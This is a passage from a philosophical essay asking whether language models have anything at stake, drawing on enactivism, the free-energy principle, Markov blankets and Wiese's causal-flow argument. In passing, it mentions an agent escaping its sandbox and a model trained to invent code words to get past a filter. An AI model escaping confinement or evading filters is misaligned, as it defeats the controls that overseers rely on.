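Seth's argument about stakes rests on self-maintenance and would hold without the free-energy principle. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff reaches a similar conclusion while defending the principle. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) ask how engineers could build an artificial agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. They think the mathematics of free energy can help describe such an agent. But minimizing free energy can't be enough to make one, because on their account pendulums also minimize free energy. They draw on enactive philosophy to explain what else such an agent needs.

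### Pendulums and steam engines

Two pendulums hanging from the same beam nudge each other by shaking it slightly, and after a while they may swing in step. Each pendulum's position then indicates the other's, so one can describe each as inferring the other's motion, and their synchronization as a fall in free energy. Kiverstein and colleagues call this *mere active inference*. Other writers have described pebbles similarly, as well as the Watt governor, a device that uses spinning weights to keep a steam engine at a steady speed.

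If the beam is too stiff for the pendulums to synchronize, free energy stays high under the description, but the pendulums are no worse off because they have no needs. So minimizing free energy doesn't show that a system has anything at stake.

In *adaptive active inference*, a system selects sequences of actions by their expected free energy, a score that combines expected information with fit to preferences. A hungry animal can leave an empty patch because of what it expects to find elsewhere, whereas a pendulum can only respond to the beam's current motion. Kiverstein and colleagues add that systems limited to mere active inference cannot actively change their relation to their surroundings. The Watt governor fits this description badly, since it closes the throttle when the engine runs too fast, although it has no way of comparing alternatives.

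A system can also compare alternatives without having anything at stake. A chess program compares huge numbers of possible continuations by where they lead, but losing a game does not endanger it.

### Processes that keep one another going

The enactive account starts from how a living thing is organized. A network of processes has *operational closure* if each process enables, and is enabled by, at least one other process in the network. The network is *precarious* if its processes would break down without this mutual support. A cell is precarious because its metabolism and membrane must keep working to continue existing. The stones of an arch also support one another, but the arch can stand for centuries without any activity, and a stone that falls out remains intact.

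Ezequiel Di Paolo added a third condition, *adaptivity*, in 2005. An adaptive system can tell, in some circumstances, whether its states are moving toward or away from the limits of what it can survive, and if they are moving toward those limits, it acts to reverse the trend. Suppose a cell dies when its energy reserve reaches zero. A cell that is merely robust carries on as before while the reserve falls, and survives if it happens to drift into food in time. An adaptive cell responds to the fall by changing direction before the reserve runs out.

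Cells meet the condition of adaptivity, but a candle flame does not, because it does nothing to find more wax when it is running out. The flame is still precarious, and it seems to have operational closure if one takes the definition literally, since its heat brings in the fuel and oxygen that keep it burning.

According to Kiverstein and colleagues, an organism with this kind of organization has a point of view from which things are good or bad for it. Sugar is good for a bacterium, whether or not anyone is watching, because it helps the bacterium keep producing itself. The bacterium would then have both causal and normative stakes, since the standard it can fail to meet is the condition of its own survival.

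Self-producing machines are hard to build, so Di Paolo proposed in 2003 that engineers could give robots habits instead. A habit such as smoking or drinking morning coffee sustains itself, because each repetition strengthens the bodily and environmental processes that lead to the next. It is also precarious, since it fades without repetition. Kiverstein and colleagues call this *sensorimotor autonomy*, and they think it could give a robot norms of its own without a metabolism.

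Habits, however, seem to give a weaker kind of stake. Someone who gives up smoking ends a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour, but few people would say that anything has been harmed. In such cases it is usually the person with the habit who matters, and a robot would need something comparable.

### A bacterium on a computer

Kiverstein and colleagues use a simulation of bacterial *chemotaxis*, movement guided by chemicals, to show that free energy can model adaptivity. Bacteria alternate between running, which takes them forward, and tumbling, which points them in a new direction. In the simulation, by Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), an agent chooses between the two by minimizing expected free energy.

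The agent tumbled when it estimated that running would do little to bring it the observations it preferred. It also learned about the effects of tumbling by doing it. As it learned, there was less left to find out, so running eventually had the higher value and the agent switched back. This produced at least some chemotaxis, with the agent running towards higher concentrations of food and tumbling away from lower ones.

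Kiverstein and colleagues interpret the change in free energy over time as feedback on how well the agent is doing. Falling free energy means the agent should carry on, and rising free energy signals a potential threat. They connect this with accounts of *valence*, the positive or negative character of an emotion.

But a rise in free energy threatens an agent only if the agent's preferences match its needs. The cell from the earlier example preferred a bound receptor with probability 0.74 and moved to a new spot. If that preference is 0.26 instead, moving has an expected free energy of 1.00 nats and staying has 0.78, so the cell stays where food is less likely. It minimizes expected free energy just as well, and on this account of valence, its valence would indicate that things are going well. A real cell with these preferences would be more likely to starve, but the simulated cell can't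 starve because it has no metabolism.

Kiverstein and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves. The simulated bacterium exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings, so it may only model autonomy without having it, much as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. Tom Froese, a co-author, had already argued in a 2019 paper with Taguchi that an organism's existence is a consequence of what it does, while a simulated agent's is not. Froese and Taguchi also held that meaning can make no difference to behaviour in a fully deterministic simulation, so a genuine agent would need some indeterminacy. This argument seems weaker, since adding a random number generator would not make the program's existence depend on what it does.

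The paper suggests that an artificial agent could have a norm of its own, that of keeping its expected free energy low. This is partly in tension with its claim that the free-energy principle needs enactive theory to explain how anything comes to matter to a system. The reversed preferences support the second claim over the first. On that view, a system has stakes because its self-production is precarious, and free energy is a way to model that self-production.

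### Language models by the same standards

Kiverstein and colleagues published their paper in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and did not discuss language models. They did say that the information computers process means something only to the computers' users. Applying their criteria to language models is an inference from their view, though a fairly direct one.

Pretraining reduces surprisal, which is roughly comparable to what the pendulums do. An agent built on a language model can go further by drafting several plans and choosing the one with the best predicted result. This resembles adaptive active inference, though such an agent need not score its plans by expected free energy. Neither the model nor the agent ordinarily consists of processes that would stop unless the whole system kept renewing them.

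A language model doesn't obviously qualify as autonomous in the sensorimotor sense either. With fixed weights, its tendencies don't weaken with disuse or strengthen with use. Within a single text, a weak model can get stuck repeating a phrase, because each repetition makes the next more likely. That loop sustains itself for a while, but it is more like a candle flame than an organism, since the model does nothing to protect it.

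Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply similar criteria to language models explicitly. (Barandiaran also worked on the model of a minimal cell that could be doing badly without yet being dead.) They require three things of an autonomous agent:

- *Individuality*: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- *Normativity*: its own conditions of survival set standards for what it does.
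- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system, more than its surroundings, is the source of their interaction, and it regulates that interaction according to its own norms.

Barandiaran and Almendros find that language models fail the first two conditions, individuality and norms, and partly fail the third, asymmetry. People maintain the model, and the hardware does not depend on what it processes, or even on whether it processes anything. The loss function is, in the paper's words, "completely extrinsic to the operations of the system". A plain chatbot responds only when prompted, but its output becomes part of its next input. Memory, planning and tools give it more influence over what happens next. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such additions bring it closer to being the source of its behaviour, but deny that they make up for the lack of individuality and norms.

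Some of their evidence is weaker than this argument. They say that a model never "realizes" its mistake unless prompted, yet they also describe reasoning models with built-in planning and self-evaluation, which can notice an error halfway through an answer and go back. This ability doesn't show that the models have norms of their own, since a spelling checker finds errors too. The important question is whether anything about the system's own continuation makes an error bad for it.

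On the enactive view, the history of a standard matters less than whether the system now depends on meeting it. This is also a reply to the objection that organisms did not choose their evolved standards any more than language models chose theirs. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a hospital patient, for whom a nurse's care is good even though the patient is not the one acting. Engineers who keep a server running serve their own purposes and those of their users, but it is hard to find a need of the model's that they also serve.

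Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reach the same conclusion from a theory of language. They write that language models "have nothing at stake" because they have no at-risk processes of self-production that their behaviour helps to stabilize. They distinguish this precariousness from *precarity*, a person's vulnerability to injustice, exploitation or injury through taking part in social life. ChatGPT risks nothing by producing a sentence, whereas even small talk can affect a person's standing with others.

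Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak", code words such as "unalive" for "dead" that people invent to get past automatic moderation on social media. People go to this trouble because the conversation matters to them. Birhane and McGann argue that if language models felt any such pressure, they would probably already be steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about.

Whether a system steers conversations is poor evidence for or against its having something at stake. Developers could train a model to return to one topic at every opportunity, and to invent code words when a filter blocked it, without giving the model anything to lose. A quiet person with a great deal to lose may never steer a conversation. The argument from self-production does not depend on such behaviour and is the better one.

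### Critics who think free energy cannot describe life

Kiverstein and colleagues hope that free energy can model precarious self-production. If it can't, the mathematics that organisms share with language models does not describe why organisms have something at stake.

#### Organisms that change what is possible for them

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) conclude that the free-energy principle, as it then stood, is "in tension" with enactive theory, partly because of how it treats history. Friston's derivation assumes that a system keeps returning to the same set of states, and they argue that the past of such a system soon stops affecting it. But organisms go through changes that make new states possible, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Di Paolo and colleagues count even ordinary adaptive acts as changes of this kind, because the organism alters its own dynamics to escape a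 course that would eventually kill it.

They also accuse Friston and others of misreading autopoiesis. An autopoietic system replaces its material but preserves its organization, the pattern in which its processes produce one another. Writers on free energy often say that a system preserves its "integrity" without making clear whether they mean its organization or its material.

Kiverstein and colleagues reply with *metastability*, a condition in which the parts of a system tend both to coordinate and to act independently. A metastable system moves among patterns of activity without settling into any of them. They argue that an agent must be metastable to balance using what it knows against finding out more, and that such an agent's behaviour will depend on its history. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models that would show this.

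Their closest example is the simulated bacterium, which switches between running and tumbling by itself, but its programmers supplied both options at the start. A caterpillar gains the ability to fly when it becomes a butterfly, even though its ancestors may have flown as adults for millions of years. The reply makes it plausible that a system can minimize free energy and have a history, but it doesn't show how the set of possible states could itself change.

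Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, points to a newer, *path-based* version of the free-energy principle, which defines surprisal over whole trajectories. The original defines it over states and assumes a steady-state density, which the path-based version doesn't need. A caterpillar's transformation can then be unsurprising, because it is part of the insect's usual life course.

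This seems to answer the objection about steady states, but it weakens the connection with survival. Most adult mayflies die within a few days. A mayfly that follows the usual path for its kind therefore has low surprisal until it dies, and one that lived for a year would have very high surprisal. In the original version, a system that lasts did at least have to spend most of its time in low-surprisal states.

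#### Who influences whom

Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021) raised a problem about interactional asymmetry. They studied when the average motion inside simple linear systems with random noise is a descent on free energy. They found that this requires an extra assumption, which excludes a certain kind of circulating flow between inside and outside. In the systems that satisfy this assumption, agent and environment can interact only symmetrically.

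A pair of variables shows why the circulating flow matters, leaving aside the sensory and active variables that would normally lie between them. Let $a$ be a variable inside the organism and $e$ one outside it, with surprisal $\tfrac12 a^2+\tfrac12 e^2-\tfrac12 ae$ plus a constant. If the noise in each has strength 1, Friston's equation for the flow gives

$$\dot a=-\left(1+\tfrac{q}{2}\right)a+\left(\tfrac12+q\right)e+\omega_a,\qquad \dot e=-\left(1-\tfrac{q}{2}\right)e+\left(\tfrac12-q\right)a+\omega_e$$

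where $q$ is the strength of the circulating flow, the part that contains $Q$ in the general equation. Without it, each variable influences the other with strength 0.5. If $q$ is −0.3, the environment influences the organism with strength 0.2 and the organism influences the environment with strength 0.8. The steady-state density is the same in both cases. How often the system is in each state therefore doesn't reveal which side is driving the other, and excluding the circulating flow forces the two influences to be equal.

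If an agent has to be the main source of its interactions, a theory that allows only equal influence will leave agents out. Unequal influence alone does not make something an agent, however. The Sun warms a stone, and the stone has almost no effect on the Sun, but neither regulates anything.

Kiverstein and colleagues answer that real systems can break the assumptions for a while and still conform to them on average over longer periods. While it breaks them, an organism could regulate its relation to its surroundings asymmetrically. The researchers regard the assumptions as deliberate distortions, like those in all scientific models.

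Whether a distortion matters depends on what the model is meant to explain. Physicists can usually ignore friction when calculating how a cannonball falls, but not when explaining how brakes work. If agency depends on asymmetry, a model that is symmetrical except for brief periods may predict an organism's average behaviour well and still leave out what makes it an agent.

#### Nave on metabolism

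In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that Friston's free-energy framework is inadequate for living organisms. According to Penguin Random House's description of the book, Nave opposes the idea that a living system survives by consistently showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. Her own account centres on the chemical and energetic demands of metabolism, which she contrasts, according to the summary on Radio and Podcast, with the framework's "sensor-guided movementism".

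Nave had already objected in a 2022 commentary that organisms are unstable structures that replace their material almost constantly. A modeller must know how such a system is organized before drawing its statistical boundary, so the mathematics cannot reveal the organization. Kiverstein and colleagues reply with a sketch in which every process in an organism has its own boundary. Process A keeps B going if A's outputs hold B's inputs within B's usual range, and B may do the same for A. The sketch captures mutual support quite well, but it still requires someone to list the processes first, which was Nave's point. Bogotá more or less accepts this and recommends that modellers identify the organism's operational closure before drawing any statistical boundary.

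In an interview for The Transmitter, *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?*, Nave suggests *constraint closure* as a better foundation. In theoretical biology, a constraint channels a process without being changed by it, as an enzyme does with a chemical reaction. A system has closure when its constraints depend on one another for their upkeep. A language model's weights would count as a constraint because they channel the computation without being changed by it, but they lack closure because the computation does nothing to maintain them.

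Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*, offer another alternative to the free-energy principle. In their account, some disorganization is useful because it lets a living system reorganize itself in ways nobody could have specified in advance. A rise in disorder is then not always a threat, and may be how an organism finds a new way to live.

### What "as if" means

Much of this dispute depends on how literally one takes the mathematics. Instrumentalists treat the free-energy principle as a tool for making predictions, while realists think its models can describe organisms at least approximately. Instrumentalists commonly argue that organisms do not literally carry out the equations, so the principle can only be a tool. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson, in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, call this inference the *literalist fallacy*. Galileo's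 models combined real projectiles with imaginary frictionless planes, and one can be a realist about such a model without believing that frictionless planes exist.

Kirchhoff and colleagues describe the bare mathematics of the principle as "a set of truisms". It represents particular creatures once researchers add a theory of how those creatures carry it out, such as active inference. In a shorter statement of the argument, Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff cite the success of active-inference models of eye-tracking as initial evidence for realism, but they do not claim that every free-energy model describes its target.

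Their argument shows that realism is possible, but not which parts of a free-energy model correspond to something real and which are idealizations like the frictionless planes. Inference is the part that matters for the comparison with language models, and Kirchhoff and Friston disagree about it.

Kirchhoff, introducing *The Idealized Mind* (2025), writes that the brain "does not literally compute" and that neurons do not actually send messages. He treats computation and representation as idealizations, like an ideal gas. Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*, responds that "as if" expresses a mathematical equivalence. An astronomer can describe the Moon's motion exactly by treating the Moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, although someone landing there would need to know about the craters. Friston argues that inference is likewise an exact description of the activity of large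 groups of neurons at a suitable scale.

In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff agrees that such a description can be exact, but only because it puts the Moon in a theoretical vacuum. Galileo argued that a ball released at one edge of a hollow must rise to the same height on the other side, whatever the hollow's shape. Real balls lose height to friction and air resistance, so his law holds in an idealized model. Kirchhoff thinks the same is true of the free-energy principle, and he does not consider this a criticism.

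The example of the Moon rather supports Kirchhoff. Tides move the Moon away from the Earth by nearly four centimetres a year, and two rigid spheres would have no tides. Treating the Moon as a simple sphere is therefore extremely accurate but not quite exact, even for an astronomer. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Kirchhoff's introduction, thinks both of them concede too much. He argues that ignoring friction removes one physical quantity from a physical description, whereas calling neural activity "inference" adds something of a different kind.

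These readings have different consequences for the claim that organisms "really" gather evidence for their own existence and language models do not. If Friston is right, organisms really do gather such evidence, in the sense that their behaviour satisfies the equations at some scale. But pendulums satisfy them too, so this sense of "really" cannot separate living things from machines. One would have to ask whether the computer running a language model satisfies the equations as a physical object, and one could not tell that from the model's loss on text.

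If Kirchhoff is right, the claim is partly backwards. A computer that trains a language model literally calculates the probability of each token, and so the model's evidence, whereas the organism's inference exists only in an idealized description of it. The organism literally keeps itself going. Bogotá similarly says that we can describe living systems as if they engaged in active inference, but that they literally engage in "sense-making", the enactive term for relating to the world as good or bad for one's own survival. Organisms would still have stakes that language models lack, but those stakes would not come from inference.

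## Markov blankets and the boundary of a language model

Whether a system maintains itself depends partly on where we draw its boundary. A bacterium's membrane marks its boundary, but "language model" could refer to a file of weights, the computation that produces a single token, a conversation, an agent that uses tools, or a data centre together with the company that runs it. Friston defines a system's boundary as a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the states inside the system statistically independent of the states outside.

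### Screening off on a small graph

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988, as a way of identifying which variables matter for estimating another one. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, explain the idea with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm. The alarm responds to movement in the house and also to surges in the electricity supply. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. Arrows show which variables influence which:

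$$\text{movement}\rightarrow\text{alarm}\leftarrow\text{surge},\qquad \text{Gloria}\leftarrow\text{alarm}\rightarrow\text{John}\leftarrow\text{tinnitus}$$

Suppose movement and a surge each have a probability of 0.1 on a given night, independently of each other, and either one sets off the alarm. The alarm then rings with probability 0.19. Gloria phones with probability 0.9 if it rings and 0.1 if it doesn't, and for John the figures are 0.8 and 0.2. At the start of the night, the probability that John will phone is 0.31. If Gloria phones, it rises to 0.61, because her call makes it more likely that the alarm is ringing. But if the owner already knows that the alarm is ringing, the probability is 0.8 whether Gloria phones or not:

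$$p(\text{Gloria},\text{John}\mid\text{alarm})=p(\text{Gloria}\mid\text{alarm})\;p(\text{John}\mid\text{alarm})$$

The alarm *screens off* Gloria's call from John's and everything else in the graph, so the alarm alone is the Markov blanket of Gloria's call. The blanket of John's call contains the alarm and the tinnitus.

In general, a variable's blanket consists of the variables that point to it, the variables it points to, and any other variables that point to that second group. The last group belongs because, once a shared effect is known, learning about one cause can change the probability of another. A surge has nothing to do with movement in the house, but either can set off the alarm. If the alarm is ringing, movement has a probability of 0.53. If the owner then learns that there was a surge, the probability falls back to 0.1, because the surge already explains the alarm.

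### From a modelling tool to a membrane

Friston divides a system's variables into four groups. *Internal* states are inside the blanket and *external* states are outside it. The blanket consists of *sensory* states, through which the outside affects the inside, and *active* states, through which the inside affects the outside. In a bacterium, the chemistry inside the cell would be internal, the receptors in its membrane would be sensory, the flagella that propel it would be active, and the sugar in the surrounding water would be external.

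In 2013, Friston used a simulated "primordial soup" to support the comparison between a Markov blanket and a cell membrane. Particles moved through a fluid and affected one another at short range, except that a third of them could not affect the others electrochemically. Once the soup had settled, Friston listed which particles influenced which, treated the eight most densely connected as internal, and applied the rule for finding a blanket. The particles in the blanket surrounded the eight, much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

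Bruineberg and colleagues find this result unsurprising, since particles that interact only at short range must have their blanket nearby. They also point out that much of the result depended on Friston's choices. A different cut-off would have given more or fewer than eight internal particles. Friston also counted electrochemical influences when looking for the blanket but ignored the Newtonian forces between the particles, which the simulation also included.

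Bruineberg and colleagues therefore distinguish two meanings of "Markov blanket". A *Pearl blanket* is a feature of a model that a modeller uses to identify which variables to consult. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a physical boundary between a system and its surroundings. They argue that writers on free energy often treat the feature of the model as if it were a physical boundary. They quote a paper in which Allen and Friston say that a system exists only as long as it conserves its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket".

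The knee-jerk reflex shows that a variable's Markov blanket can include things outside a system's boundary. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick. A motor command from the patient's brain can also make those neurons fire. A variable's Markov blanket includes the other direct causes of its effects, so the hammer is in the blanket of the motor command, though hardly anyone would call it part of the patient's boundary.

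The location of the blanket depends on how finely the modeller describes the system. This graph leaves out the tendon through which the hammer reaches the neurons, and adding it moves the blanket. Adding closer causes, down to the ions at the last synapse, moves the blanket again each time.

### The realist reply

The article appeared with 35 commentaries, several of which defend blankets as real boundaries. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff accept that a scientist has to choose where to place a blanket in a model, but they deny that the choice is arbitrary, because it reflects an interest in autopoiesis. They think an idealized model can still describe autopoiesis, and that denying this would commit the literalist fallacy. Kiefer and Hohwy use the map example to argue for the opposite conclusion. A hiker who sees closely spaced contour lines expects a steep climb and finds one, so the lines represent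 something in the landscape. They also argue that a system with many blankets has many real patterns of dependence, some more interesting than others.

Friston also says that blankets model the actual boundaries of living systems. He agrees that no single blanket is privileged, but does not think this makes any of them arbitrary. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, make the stronger claim that a thing could not exist if nothing separated its states from everything else. Critics accuse them of confusing the scientist's map with the territory. Ramstead and his coauthors reply that the free-energy principle is a map of the part of the territory that itself behaves like a map, so the scientist's model and the system's own model remain distinct.

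In *The Emperor Is Naked*, their reply to the commentaries, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that a Friston blanket is more than a Pearl blanket in a system that changes over time, because it needs further assumptions about which groups of variables may influence one another. They accept that someone could be a realist about boundaries without thinking that the world is literally made of graphs. But they argue that such a realist needs a stable, non-arbitrary way of matching the model to the system, and that existing simulations take the match for granted. Like Nave, they also argue that the modeller has to select the inside before looking for its blanket. The philosopher Marco Facchin concludes in a commentary that using blankets to discover where a system ends is circular.

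Kiefer and Hohwy seem right that a blanket can correspond to something real, but that isn't enough to find the edge of a system. The contour lines at 200 and 210 metres both correspond to real heights, and neither is the edge of the mountain. Both sides accept that a system has many blankets, so finding its edge requires some further way to tell which of them, if any, is the system's boundary.

### Three tests for a boundary

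A boundary that matters to a system's survival should do more than separate variables. Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono object that active inference presupposes a blanket and does not make one, whereas a cell builds its membrane through its own metabolism. This suggests testing a boundary in three ways:

- *Screening*: the boundary makes inside and outside independent, once one knows its state.
- *Upkeep*: the system's own activity maintains the boundary.
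- *Loss*: without the boundary, the processes inside stop or fall apart.

Loss has to mean more than that an old description no longer applies. If it meant only that, every candidate would pass automatically, because Ramstead and colleagues hold that a thing stops being that thing once it is no longer separate from its surroundings.

A system with memory can fail the screening condition. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl give the example of a friend who hands you a phone number on a piece of paper. You memorize it and put the paper away in a box. Your memory and the paper now share the 16.1 nats of information in a random seven-digit number, but nothing you currently see or do contains any of it. Your present senses and actions therefore don't screen off your brain from the box. Under mild assumptions, inside and outside do become independent given their starting states and the whole *history* of what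 the system has sensed and done. Friston's version uses only the present, and Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that a system with such a blanket could not draw on past experience unless it left its steady state.

Allowing for history, the candidates compare with a cell and a candle flame as follows:

| Boundary around | Screening | Upkeep | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cell | Roughly | Yes | Yes |
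| A candle flame | Poorly | Yes | Yes |
| The weights | Trivially, while they are fixed | No | No |
| One forward pass | Almost perfectly | No | No |
| A conversation with its context window | Yes, given the full text and the weights | Barely | No |
| An agent with tools and memory | Depends on its permissions | Partly, in some cases | Usually not |
| The hardware with the company that runs it | Very roughly | Yes | Usually |

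#### The cell and the flame

Nave cites estimates that the slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its entire cell membrane in about 4 to 10 minutes. A cell that stopped replacing its membrane would lose its boundary and die. Friston has argued that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket because its particles are in constant flux, but Nave points out that the same is true of a membrane.

A better reason to doubt that the flame passes the screening test is that gas flows straight through it, so it has no surface whose state could separate inside from outside. Yet the flame keeps itself burning and goes out if a draught disperses the burning region. It does badly on screening and well on upkeep and loss, the reverse of most candidate boundaries for a language model.

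#### The weights and the forward pass

Fixed weights pass the screening test trivially, because a number that never varies is independent of everything and needs no blanket. During training the weights do vary, because the training program uses the data to update them. File permissions and backups protect the weights, and the model's computations contribute to neither. Even without write protection, the weights stay the same until somebody overwrites them.

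A *forward pass* is the computation that turns a context into probabilities for the next token. Its intermediate results serve as internal states, the tokens in the context as sensory states, and the output probabilities as active states. The tokens and the weights determine every intermediate result, so knowing who wrote the prompt, or why, adds no information about those results. This separation between inside and outside is more complete than in any cell. It isn't quite perfect on real servers, where rounding can vary slightly with the number of other requests the machine is handling.

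The blanket depends on what one counts as inside the model. If the inside includes the output probabilities, then the token that the program picks becomes the active state, and the random number it uses to pick the token also joins the blanket.

The forward pass does nothing to maintain its separation from the rest of the world, and it doesn't stop when that separation is breached. For example, researchers sometimes steer a model's behaviour by adding numbers directly to the activations in its intermediate layers. This bypasses the supposed sensory states, but the pass still runs to the end and produces a token.

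#### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, the model's stored intermediate results are inside the boundary, the user is outside, and text passes between them. The latest message alone does not screen off one from the other, because the stored results and the user's memory both reflect earlier messages. But the context window contains those messages too, so it is almost literally the history that Virgo and colleagues require, of which an organism has no complete record.

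A model and its user may also have learned from the same encyclopedia before the conversation, and so share information that never appears in the text. The text then separates them statistically only if one treats the model's weights as known.

The model helps a little to maintain the boundary between itself and the outside, since it normally produces the marker that ends its own turn. The surrounding software does the rest. If someone secretly edits the model's earlier replies, the boundary has failed, but the conversation continues from the altered text.

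An agent fits Friston's fourfold division of states better than the other candidates. The model and its memory files are internal, tool calls are active, tool results are sensory, and the websites and databases the agent uses are external. How well this boundary separates internal from external states depends on the agent's permissions. If another program can write to the memory files, it can change the internal states without going through a tool result.

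Some agents do part of their own upkeep, such as backing up their memory or repairing the software they run on, but they rarely keep the machine itself running. They differ more clearly from cells in what happens when they lose their boundary. Developers often confine an agent to a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what it can reach. An agent that escapes its sandbox has lost this boundary but keeps running and can do more than before, whereas a cell stops functioning when its membrane bursts.

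#### The company

A company replaces broken processors, pays for electricity, guards its network and enforces its contracts. If it loses control of its property and accounts, it usually goes out of business, although somebody may buy the weights. The company's boundary does a poor job of screening off the inside from the outside, because employees talk to their friends and read the news, and much of what they learn never passes through official channels. Of all the candidates, though, the company is the most like a cell in how it maintains its boundary and in what happens when it loses that boundary.

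This result doesn't transfer to the model, even if the model earns money for the company and so helps pay for the machines that run it. An enzyme belongs to a similar loop of mutual support, because it helps maintain the cell that makes it. But when food runs out the cell starves, and we would not normally say that the enzyme has something to lose. The company also includes people, who have stakes of their own and do most of the upkeep.

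### Why a programmer's boundary can pass only the screening test

Screening depends on which variables influence which, and programmers control this directly. They usually write a function to use only the values passed to it, because hidden influences make programs hard to understand and repair. The function's inputs and outputs then form an unusually clean Markov blanket.

Conditional independence does not specify what maintains a boundary or how the boundary could be lost. The equation for Gloria and John has no term for who installed the alarm or who changes its batteries. Similarly, a program's boundary holds because a programmer wrote it that way and the hardware executes the code reliably, regardless of what the function computes.

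The same thing happens outside software. Thomas Parr, a colleague of Friston's, describes three beads in a row with a spring between each pair of neighbours. Given the position of the middle bead, the positions of the outer two are independent, so the middle bead is a physical Markov blanket. But the outer beads do nothing to maintain it, and if someone removes it they are still beads. A defender of Friston blankets can fairly say that the beads have a real boundary, but nothing's survival depends on it.

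### Wiese's argument about causal flow

A programmer's blanket may also fail to match the physical machine underneath it. The philosopher Wanja Wiese thinks this mismatch might separate a conscious system from a mere simulation of one. Wiese (2024), in *Artificial consciousness*, assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness in living organisms, but leaves open whether they are enough in machines. Wiese then uses the free-energy principle to find what else a machine might need, and derives four conditions that conscious organisms satisfy:

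- *Implementation*: the computations depend closely on the particular hardware, as in Hinton's mortal computation.
- *Energy*: the computations use little energy by the standards of current computers.
- *Causal flow*: the physical states that carry the computation influence one another in the same pattern as the states in the computational description.
- *Existence*: the system continues to exist partly because of these computations.

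Wiese doubts that artificial consciousness would require efficiency or a close dependence on particular hardware, and thinks the existence condition may be too strong, which leaves causal flow as the remaining condition.

Most computers have a *von Neumann architecture*, which keeps the processor separate from the memory that holds both the program and the data. Such a computer could simulate the cell from the earlier example by storing one number for the nutrient, one for the receptor and one for the cell's belief. In a real cell, a nutrient molecule binds to the receptor, which changes shape and sets off a reaction inside the cell. In the computer, the processor fetches the numbers for the receptor and the belief, calculates a new belief, and writes it back to memory, so the receptor's number affects the belief's number only through the processor.

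The simulated cell has a Markov blanket, in which the receptor stands between the nutrient and the cell's belief. The parts of the computer that represent the cell are not arranged in the same way, because the processor stands between every pair of numbers, including pairs that the simulation keeps apart.

Language models mostly run on graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations in parallel. These chips still fetch weights and intermediate results from memory and write new results back, so by Wiese's reasoning they also lack the causal flow of an organism.

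#### What hardware would qualify

Wiese suggests that computers that do not separate memory from processing may satisfy the condition. In some neuromorphic chips, each artificial neuron stores its own state and sends signals to others over dedicated connections. Other experimental chips store a weight as the electrical conductance of a component and multiply by it by passing a current through the component. If surgeons replaced a brain's neurons with silicon equivalents, the brain would qualify too, so Wiese's argument does not require a system to be made of carbon or cells.

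Changing the chip would not be enough, because Wiese also requires the internal states to encode beliefs about the same external states they interact with through the blanket. A neuromorphic chip that controlled a robot could meet this requirement if its beliefs were about the robot's surroundings. A chip that simulated both an agent and its world would have to reproduce the separation between the two in its wiring.

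#### Chips or minds

One objection is that this concerns chips and not minds. Suppose the same language model produces exactly the same words on a graphics processor and on a neuromorphic chip. If it could be conscious only on the neuromorphic chip, no one could tell the difference from what it wrote. Schwitzgebel regarded a similar consequence of biological naturalism as unnatural but possible.

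Wiese's positive argument starts from the idea that consciousness does not depend on the observer's perspective. A simulated storm makes things wet only from the point of view of someone inside the simulation, whereas a creature is either conscious or not. Wiese therefore asks whether one could take the part of the machine that realizes a simulated agent and connect it to a body in our world. One could in principle do this with a brain in a vat or a silicon brain without changing its internal structure. One could not do it with a von Neumann computer that also simulates the agent's surroundings, because the agent and the surroundings use the same processor and memory. One could copy the agent's software into a robot, but the original hardware would stay behind. Wiese has no conclusive argument against someone who thinks that copying the software is enough.

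Detachability and causal flow are less closely linked than this suggests. Suppose one ordinary computer runs an agent and another, connected by a cable, runs its simulated world. An engineer could unplug the agent's computer and connect it to a robot without changing anything inside it. A language model that runs on its own servers and receives text from elsewhere is already in much the same position, so it would pass the detachment test even though its hardware fails the causal-flow condition.

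It is also unclear what counts as direct influence. Other molecules lie between a receptor and the chemistry it affects, just as a processor lies between two numbers in memory. A coarse description leaves out both kinds of intermediary. At that level, each cycle of the simulation produces a new belief from the old belief and the receptor, as in the cell. Wiese could reply that a processor is special because all the influences pass through it, while the molecules in a cell form many separate pathways. This physical difference is real, but Wiese would still need a reason to think it matters for consciousness, and the free-energy principle doesn't provide one.

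Causal flow also does not give a system causal stakes. A neuromorphic chip that runs on mains electricity could have the right pattern of influence and do nothing to keep itself intact. The existence condition is the one relevant to causal stakes. Simulated organisms fail it because the computer does not depend on their success. Wiese says that living organisms, by contrast, "give a damn" because they exist partly by virtue of what they compute. He does not offer the additional argument needed to make this a requirement for consciousness.

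## Inference learned in advance and inference done on the spot

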